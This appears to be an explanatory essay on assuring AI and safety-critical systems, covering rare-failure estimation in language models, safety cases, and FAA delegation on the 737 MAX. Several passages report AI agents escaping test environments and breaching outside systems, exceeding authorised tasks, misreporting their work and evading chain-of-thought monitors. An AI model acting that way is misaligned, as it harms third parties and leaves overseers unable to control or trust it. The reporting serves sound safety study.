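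The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real system. A driving simulator has the same weakness if its tyres grip better than real ones.

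To test GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed its own employees' programming tasks. Transformer reports that in about 1 in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. At that rate, an assistant handling 400 tasks a day in a hospital would do something like this about once a day.

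### Behaviour too rare for the test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries. A test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing such an answer. A service that receives a million queries a day will produce one daily on average, and people send language models billions of queries a day.

Testers usually take one answer per question, so they can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers let it choose words at random in the usual way and collected 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful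 answer. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

A program judged the answers, and over so many samples even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly classified one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the program is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but the 74 per cent may still be somewhat too high.

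Collecting 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with the technique that engineers use for dangerous cut-ins, which is to make the rare event common and then correct for it. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, collect k answers x from this unsafe version, and calculate

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

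Here p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocuous rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is little help in predicting the risk of another.

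*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from untested queries by extrapolating from the riskiest tested ones. The researchers first estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a negligible probability, and a few account for most of the risk. The highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. The researchers found that each time the number of queries increases tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moves closer to zero by a roughly constant factor.

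In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

| Riskiest share of queries | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
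|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The test might not have produced a single bad answer, yet it predicts that among 100,000 queries to a service, one will produce a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest queries instead of two points. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

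A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but too rough to show that a system meets a limit like the triage team's. The forecast also depends on ten queries, which may be unusual by chance. It assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will send different ones.

Both methods use probabilities or internal activity that outside testers often cannot see. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models whose internals are hidden and applies it to excessive use of computing resources in 12 models, two of them frontier models. All these methods require someone to name the behaviour first. Replaying real conversations can reveal behaviour that nobody had named, but only if there are enough of them. As Williams and colleagues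 acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10 per cent.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, some tests themselves caused harm. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

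These test plans wrongly assumed that the equipment was "closed". A team that tests an agent therefore has to analyse the hazards of the test as well as those of the product, check the barriers separately, and have someone who can stop the run quickly. In September, an OpenAI agent that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

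OpenAI responded to the July incident with a new test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and a chance to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In AISI's tests, however, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out a simulated attack on unauthorised targets, Mint reports. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

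Astra is the more capable hacker, so it may complete more of the attacks it begins. It may also have learned to avoid situations that resemble the July incident without learning the general rule. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the second explanation. It points out that Astra improved most in tests that resembled the incident, while its rate of misbehaviour in more realistic work fell only by a factor of two or three. OpenAI's replay of more than 54,000 employee tasks also found an improvement, with about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol, but the 0 per cent result covers only one kind of situation.

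### The model that OpenAI did not release

Testing before release can also work as intended. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report its actions accurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

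The model had improved in another respect, giving up less easily on hard tasks. Mint describes this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. A hospital would face the same trade-off with its assistant. An assistant that keeps trying after the laboratory system rejects an order is helpful unless it gets around a rejection that a pharmacist intended.

The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can detect when a model has become worse, and that the company will sometimes act on the result at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that the models that pass are safe, because a comparison with the previous version shows only which did better, and a safety claim needs a failure rate and a limit to compare it with.

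Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. By OpenAI's account, which thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. A nurse who relies on the assistant's word that it has ordered a blood test would want to know how often that statement is false on her ward.

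## Writing the safety case and trying to break it

By this stage the triage team has results from several kinds of test, none of which shows on its own that patients will be safe. A safety case combines these results into one argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. European regulators have relied on safety cases for decades. As Kelly (2003) explains, companies there once had to show that they had followed detailed codes, but now they must argue that their systems are acceptably safe and support the argument with evidence.

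### From separate results to one argument

A safety case starts from a top claim, which its writers break into sub-claims that together would make the top claim true. They keep dividing until a test result or other evidence can support each claim directly. They also write down the conditions in which each claim holds, the assumptions they have not proved, and why they divided the claim as they did. Many engineers draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), now in version 3, sets out the rules for the notation.

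People who write safety cases leave out the assumptions more often than any other part. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* criticizes many existing cases for leaving them implicit, because nobody can then reliably work out which parts of the argument a later change affects. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* calls for a case that leaves no gaps for the certifier to fill and that an outsider can check with much less effort than it took to write. It also advises engineers to write the case while they design the system, because they can then choose a design that is easier to argue for.

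Here is a small case for the triage alarm, with invented figures. The brackets show what connects each claim to its support.

- On the adult wards of the three hospitals, no more than 10 patients per 100,000 patient-days deteriorate without a nurse's attention. (Arithmetic, if all the claims below are true.)
  - The team's list of hazards has no significant gaps. (Judgement: engineers and ward nurses drew up the list together.)
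  - The model, the equipment and the nurses who answer calls together miss no more than 100 of the 500 patients who deteriorate. (Arithmetic: 80 + 10 + 10.)
    - The model identifies at least 84 per cent of these patients, on average and in every named group. (Data: it found 264 of 300 in the held-out test.)
    - Monitors and pagers lose no more than 2 per cent of calls. (Data: they lost none of 300 test calls.)
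    - Nurses fail to answer no more than 2 per cent of calls. (Data: they answered all 200 calls in a ward trial.)
  - Nurses on their rounds notice nine out of ten of the patients missed. (Judgement: they did so with the old score, and the team expects no change.)
  - The wards keep to the stated conditions, including at most eight patients per nurse. (Judgement: managers have agreed to this.)

According to Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, industrial safety cases normally combine numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest, and complete statistics for a whole system are usually neither available nor required.

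Each of the three test results supports its average figure with 95 per cent confidence, but the confidence that all three figures hold at once may be as low as 85 per cent, because the 5 per cent chances of error can add up. The calculation is also based on 500 patients deteriorating per 100,000 patient-days, with no margin for a higher rate. If a bad winter raises that number to 600, the same percentages leave 12 patients unattended instead of 10.

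### AMLAS and UL 4600

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, version 1, February 2021) provides templates for structuring the safety argument about a trained model and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages, and each contributes a part of the argument. A later journal article, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), applies the method to an object detector in a self-driving car.

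| Stage | What the team argues | In the triage alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Which hazards the model can contribute to | A low score for a sick patient means that no nurse comes |
| Safety requirements | Meeting the model's requirements is enough for the system to meet its own | The figure of 84 per cent follows from the limit of 10 unattended patients |
| Data | The data are complete, accurate and balanced enough | The records include nights, weekends and patients on beta blockers |
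| Learning | The type of model and the way of training it suit the requirements | The team records why it accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept out of training | Independent testers run the 300 cases |
| Deployment | The model still meets them inside the real system, and somebody watches the assumptions | Temperatures arrive in Celsius, and staff check the patient mix every month |

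Hodge and colleagues explain that if the model fails verification, the team goes back to an earlier stage to collect more data or change the requirements. The second row is probably the most useful, because developers often report an accuracy without showing why it is enough. But AMLAS covers only the branch of the safety case that concerns the model, so in the triage case it would not help with the claim about nurses on their rounds.

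The relevant standard for a vehicle that drives without human supervision is UL 4600, or UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It asks the developer for a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance, as well as the people around the vehicle who are not operating it, and it provides long lists of topics the case should address. The third and current edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

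Prompts help a team remember known hazards, but a team could answer every prompt and still miss a new hazard. UL describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and expects design teams to add their own items to the lists.

### Attacking the triage case

Reviewers should first look for what the case leaves out. The top claim of the triage case counts only patients who deteriorate unattended, so nothing in the case limits the harm that false alarms can cause to others. A nurse who hurries to a false alarm leaves up to seven other patients, and one of them may fall while getting out of bed. Reviewers will find such a gap more easily by reading incident reports from other hospitals than by rereading the argument. They can also ask a nurse who has worked with a similar alarm and had no part in writing the case.

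They can then check whether the evidence comes from the right conditions by noting where, when and with which version the team obtained each result. If the ward trial took place in May, when each nurse had six patients, the 200 answered calls provide little evidence about a nurse with eight, though the claim covers her too. Herd and colleagues make such gaps visible by keeping a separate tally for each situation. When they applied their method to software that detects people in road scenes, they found weak spots and missing data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. A triage team that kept a tally for each staffing level would see that it had no results for nurses with eight patients.

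Two pieces of evidence may also share a source. Suppose that, besides running the held-out test, the team asked experienced nurses to look through the records of the 36 patients whom the model missed, and the nurses recognised 33 as seriously ill. Both results start from the hospitals' list of patients who deteriorated, so the nurses' review is less independent support for the claim about rounds than it seems. If staff recorded some unexpected deaths as expected ones, those patients are missing from both results. Reviewers can find the shared source by tracing each result back to its raw data, and can look for missing patients by comparing the list with another record, such as the resuscitation team's call log.

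The last thing to look for is a claim that no result could refute, such as "The list of hazards has no significant gaps." If a reviewer points out that the list omits the risk of falls, the team can answer that this gap is not significant, and it could say the same of any other. A better claim would be that four nurses from another hospital, given two days and three years of incident reports, find no hazard missing from the list. This claim is more modest, but a result could refute it, and in this case probably would.

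### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the loss. The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn it up, and another company, QinetiQ, had an independent role.

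The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Haddon-Cave Review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. He later told the Piper 25 oil and gas conference that the case had produced a large amount of paper and missed obvious risks.

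Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers had modified the aircraft in that time, so part of the record came from flying under different conditions. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that a suitable assessment would have picked up the risks these changes introduced, including those from in-flight refuelling. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the record also included earlier incidents that should have served as a warning.

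One of the Review's 84 recommendations was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would look for risks. The government accepted 80 of the recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014).

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem with safety cases is the method itself as well as how people apply it. She advised the US presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as the remedy. After studying them, she came to oppose their use as the basis of US regulation. Her paper on the subject is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

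When Leveson (2014) summarised her arguments on a mailing list for safety engineers, she began with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The regulator who reads their argument may adopt their way of thinking instead of challenging it. In another message, Leveson argued that a prescribed process avoids this because the company does not choose which information to give the regulator.

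Ladkin replied by asking why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. The history of MCAS on the 737 MAX weakens both positions. Boeing worked within a prescribed process, but its engineers still had to choose a severity rating, and the FAA accepted their choice. A prescribed process gives a company less freedom to select favourable evidence, but it cannot remove every judgement that bias might affect.

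Defenders of safety cases rely on three remedies. One is independent challenge by reviewers whose job is to find fault with the case. Nimrod shows that appointing an independent organisation is not enough. The reviewers also need time, access to the raw data and the power to delay the release. A company could also test the reviewers by planting ten errors in a copy of the case and counting how many they find.

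Another remedy is to record doubts in the safety case. About 15 of the 300 test patients would be taking beta blockers. Even if the model caught all 15, the team would be three short of the 18 patients it needs to claim 95 per cent confidence for this group. The team would state this shortfall in the case, name the person who will collect more records, and keep the old score running for these patients until then.

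The remaining remedy is to state how much confidence each claim deserves. Herd and colleagues use three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the simplest version, with r successes and s failures,

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

| Claim | Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifies patients, all groups | 264 | 36 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
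| Model identifies patients on beta blockers | 15 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Nurses with eight patients answer calls | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A plain success rate would be 88 per cent for all patients and 100 per cent for those on beta blockers, which makes the result with less evidence look better. In the table, the two results have almost equal belief, but the uncertainty is far greater for patients on beta blockers. The table also shows that the team knows nothing yet about nurses with eight patients. The method works well for counts of test results. It is less convincing for expert opinion, where somebody has to make up the numbers, and precise figures can make a guess look more reliable than it is.

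### Do safety cases improve safety?

There is very little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but reject some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as that companies only ever write the case at the end of development. They also point out that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and a country that introduces safety cases usually changes other rules at the same time.

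The Nimrod Review does not settle the question. It shows that a bad safety case can leave a fatal hazard in place, and Human Factors 101 adds that the Nimrod case gave false reassurance and took resources away from real safety work. Haddon-Cave's view that a good case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about a hypothetical case.

Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment. They would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence with the same planted errors, one group with a safety case and the other with ordinary test reports, and compare how many errors each group finds. This would test whether the structured argument helps people notice mistakes, though it would not measure accidents.

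### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical future model. The sketches assumed that the developer could not rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it was deliberately underperforming in tests of its abilities.

By 2026 developers had begun to require evidence before training as well as before release. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 29 September it proposed guidelines for all such runs, reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They include these measures:

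- Developers check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, so that training does not reward cheating.
- Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, because a model graded on it might learn to hide its intentions.
- Developers track how often the model recognises a test, and set a level that blocks further progress.
- Monitors can pause a run automatically, and agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter.

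According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also provide for written dissents before a run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These steps allow doubts to be recorded and the run to be challenged, although everyone who approves it works for the company. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. That doubt is reasonable, because a list of precautions makes a safety case only if someone shows that together they keep a stated harm below a stated limit.

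The guidelines covered only training. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

A safety case for a training run is easier to write because its top claim can be as narrow as "no agent will reach a system outside its closed environment." This claim can be proved false, as it was in September when an agent reached a public chatbot. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train such models only without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out. This evidence is weak because the model in training may become more capable than the models that tested the barriers. Under its guidelines, OpenAI partly addresses this by using copies saved during the run as attackers, but a saved copy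 is always older than the model it stands in for.

A safety case for release is harder to write. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context", but a general-purpose model has no single context. The list of hazards is also plainly incomplete. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations and restored limited access. A safety case based only on the earlier evaluations would have missed those failures.

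The evidence about a model's intentions is weaker still, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it adds monitoring and containment. But a model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning could get past both the evaluations and the monitors if they both depend on that reasoning.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity roughly tracks how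 capable a model is, so it could help to decide when a developer must give the others a safety case. The developer would need separate evidence that its monitoring works, because perplexity doesn't measure this.

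## What regulators check and what they delegate

In many industries, a company has to satisfy an authority before it can sell or use a safety-critical system. The authority reads plans and records, checks samples of them, and watches or runs a few tests, but it rarely repeats the company's work.

In Rushby's account of aircraft certification, the FAA and the manufacturer first agree on the "certification basis", the rules and any special conditions that apply to the aircraft. The manufacturer then proposes its "means of compliance", the methods it will use to show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA approves software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. DO-178B, the software guide in force when Rushby wrote, set 66 objectives for the most critical software and 28 for the less critical level D. Reviewers meet the developers at a few planned stages and look for records showing that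 the developers met those objectives.

Suppose a program has 5,000 requirements, and a reviewer traces 60 of them to their code and tests without finding a mistake. By the 3/n rule, she can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the requirements have mistakes. But if only 10 of the 5,000 have one, her sample has about an 11 per cent chance of including any of them. She can use a sample to judge whether a team works carefully, but she will probably miss any particular fault.

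A medical device reviewer also works mainly from documents. For the triage alarm, she would read the intended use, the hazard analysis and the test report. She could ask who checked the labels and how many of the test patients took beta blockers. She would not normally run the model on patients she chose herself, so she would be unlikely to discover a patient group the team had not thought of.

### Four arrangements

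The table compares four ways of dividing the work. The last row describes how the European Union's AI Act will apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act's duties for these systems have not yet started.

| Arrangement | Who decides before deployment | Who holds the evidence | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certification (US) | The FAA, with company employees making many of the findings on its behalf | Mostly the manufacturer; the FAA receives plans, summaries and selected reports | The FAA can order changes or ground the fleet |
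| Medical device review (US) | The FDA, for most devices of moderate or high risk | The manufacturer; the FDA receives a submission and can inspect the rest | The FDA receives incident reports, inspects factories and can order some recalls |
| Vehicle self-certification (US) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | NHTSA can test cars, demand information, investigate and order recalls |
| Conformity assessment (EU AI Act) | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for some products | The provider, which must keep a technical file for ten years | National authorities can demand the file, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines |

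Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection. Some states require a permit for driverless cars, but no federal official had to approve the August 2025 Waymo software release that led cars to pass stopped school buses.

Regulators in other countries test some driving systems before sale. The National Academies cite a United Nations regulation that requires automatic lane-keeping systems to pass a standard set of scenarios. They would like more tests like this, with independent experts regularly changing the scenarios so that companies don't design for the test. They also want manufacturers to show that a system is safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to study it after accidents.

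The FAA usually gets involved early in development, when a manufacturer can still change the design cheaply, while NHTSA more often gets involved near the end. Early involvement helps only if the regulator learns about the features that matter, which did not happen with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### How company employees act for the FAA

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Some are engineers who work for a manufacturer and have individual FAA approval. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a whole unit inside a company.

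For each part of the aircraft, the company writes a certification plan that lists the rules the part must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. The FAA decides which findings of compliance to make itself, and it audits the company unit that makes the rest. For each finding left to the unit, a member examines the test report or analysis and signs, on the FAA's behalf, that the design complies.

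The fullest account of delegation on the 737 MAX is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It found that the Boeing unit doing certification work for the FAA had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, about one for every 62 people in the unit. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work.

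At first the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans for the MAX. It delegated more items as the project went on, including the safety documents on MCAS.

### What did not reach the FAA

Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but they received the information in pieces. Boeing had written many of the certification documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, nobody could have learned from these documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents.

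The hazard assessment also reached the FAA too late for the agency to influence the design, when it was about to authorise official test flights. The FAA received only a summary, while Boeing kept the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, in internal documents. The draft manual for pilots no longer mentioned MCAS, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the system.

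Boeing employees who acted for the FAA could have filled some of these gaps. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that some of these employees raised important problems inside Boeing but did not keep the FAA adequately informed. Boeing's procedures help explain why. Employees first had to try to resolve concerns within their unit. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand a method the agency had already documented, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

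Faults that the company knew about could also go unreported after certification. An alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the House investigation, wrote that Boeing hid this from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the procedure, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The certification would have passed an audit that checked only whether each required step had taken place.

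Judging in hindsight, the review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer in a way that the regulations did not address, and FAA staff who understood this would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

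One of the mistakes was in the FAA's own guidance, so even with better information, the agency would not have caught it by checking a design against that guidance. The guidance assumed that pilots respond within three seconds, a figure that came from instructions to test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect. The review team found no studies that supported the figure, which was decades old.

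### What the 2020 Act changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to the MAX inquiries:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.
- Before it delegates the safety assessment of a critical feature, the FAA must review the assumptions about how people will respond.
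- The FAA approves the individual members of an airliner manufacturer's unit, and gives them advisers at the agency whom they can contact.
- Managers who put pressure on unit members face penalties, and employees who report safety problems have legal protection.

The Act also required an outside panel to review how manufacturers use delegation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA accepted all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

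The 737 MAX 10 was the first airliner to go through the Act's full requirements. According to CAPA – Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the FAA required several improvements before certifying it, including an enhanced angle-of-attack system. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that Boeing plans to introduce the system across the MAX family.

The new angle-of-attack system is evidence that the reforms changed a design, but it is harder to tell whether they changed what companies report. Disclosure duties work best for features a company already recognises as critical. A company can still misjudge how important a fault is, which is why airlines questioned Boeing's handling of a fault in its version 14 navigation software.

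Some older rules have also survived. For a modified aircraft, the FAA applies its latest standards mainly to the parts that the change affects. The rules for the MAX therefore ranged from those of 1967 to recent ones. The review team found that this approach handled separate changes well but did not adequately address their combined effects. The inspector general recommended updating this approach in 2021. That recommendation was one of two, out of 14, still open in June 2026. The other concerned how the FAA records its evaluation of an aircraft from the pilots' point of view.

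### The case for delegation and the case against

Rushby accepts that delegation can look like a conflict of interest, but notes that company engineers may know their system better than any outsider and that delegating to them makes many more reviewers available. If the FAA's 24 engineers had tried to repeat the work of 1,500 people, they would have had to skip nearly all of it or delay the aircraft for years.

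Most aviation authorities delegate, and the US had only one airline passenger death in more than ten years before the MAX crashes. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a committee of outside experts opposed any attempt to "systematically dismantle" the system. In Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company*, the FAA's acting head insisted that the agency keeps strict oversight and that delegation was therefore "not self-certification".

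Critics object that company employees who act for the FAA in effect work for both the agency and the company, but only the company pays them. The Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass. The review team found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit, and the FAA had already made a formal finding about such pressure based on its own interviews. In an FAA survey cited by the House Transportation Committee, 54 per cent of staff in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

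Oversight is also limited by what the regulator knows. The review team did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided that the FAA stays adequately involved. On the MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for it independently.

The evidence supports delegating routine findings more than judgements about new functions. A company engineer can check whether a wire meets a fire standard, and an FAA auditor can later repeat the check. But whoever decides whether a new function is dangerous must be free to say that it is. This freedom matters more if the authority gives less attention to functions with low severity ratings, because a company that rates a function too low then also reduces the chance that anyone will notice the error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers report every change of function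 early, whatever its preliminary rating.

Regulators of AI systems face the same shortage of staff and knowledge. A hospital regulator with two machine learning specialists would have to rely on developers for most of the testing. But the specialists could choose the test hospitals, withhold some of the test patients' data from the developer, and interview the people who labelled the data. These checks take much less time than repeating the full evaluation and are harder for the developer to prepare for.

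### The 737 MAX 7 exemption

Regulators sometimes grant an exemption to a system that they know breaks a rule. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA granted one for the 737 MAX 7 in September 2023.

The exemption concerned the stall management yaw damper, a computer that supplies data to the stall warning system. Boeing had adjusted its software for the shorter fuselage, and later discovered that the computer did not meet rules requiring critical equipment to keep working after a lightning strike or exposure to radiation. Boeing told the FAA that a failure from either cause could make the rudder swing back and forth. The FAA classed this as catastrophic because it could put more load on the structure than the design allows.

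Boeing argued that the computer was still safe because it used the same hardware as the computers on other 737s, which had a good service record, and because the software changes were small. It judged the failure "not a practical possibility", and the FAA agreed. The agency required Boeing to submit by 1 August 2025 a way to update aircraft in service, and it barred any MAX 7 from flying after 1 March 2027 without the update.

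Invented figures can illustrate how the service record and the deadline each limit the risk. Suppose that 6,000 aircraft with this hardware had each flown 3,000 hours a year for 15 years without the failure. That is 270 million hours, so the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate is about one in 90 million hours, which is 11 times the limit of one in a billion hours. But if 100 MAX 7s flew for three years before the update, they would fly only 900,000 hours in total. Even at one failure in 90 million hours, the chance of a failure in that time would be 1 per cent.

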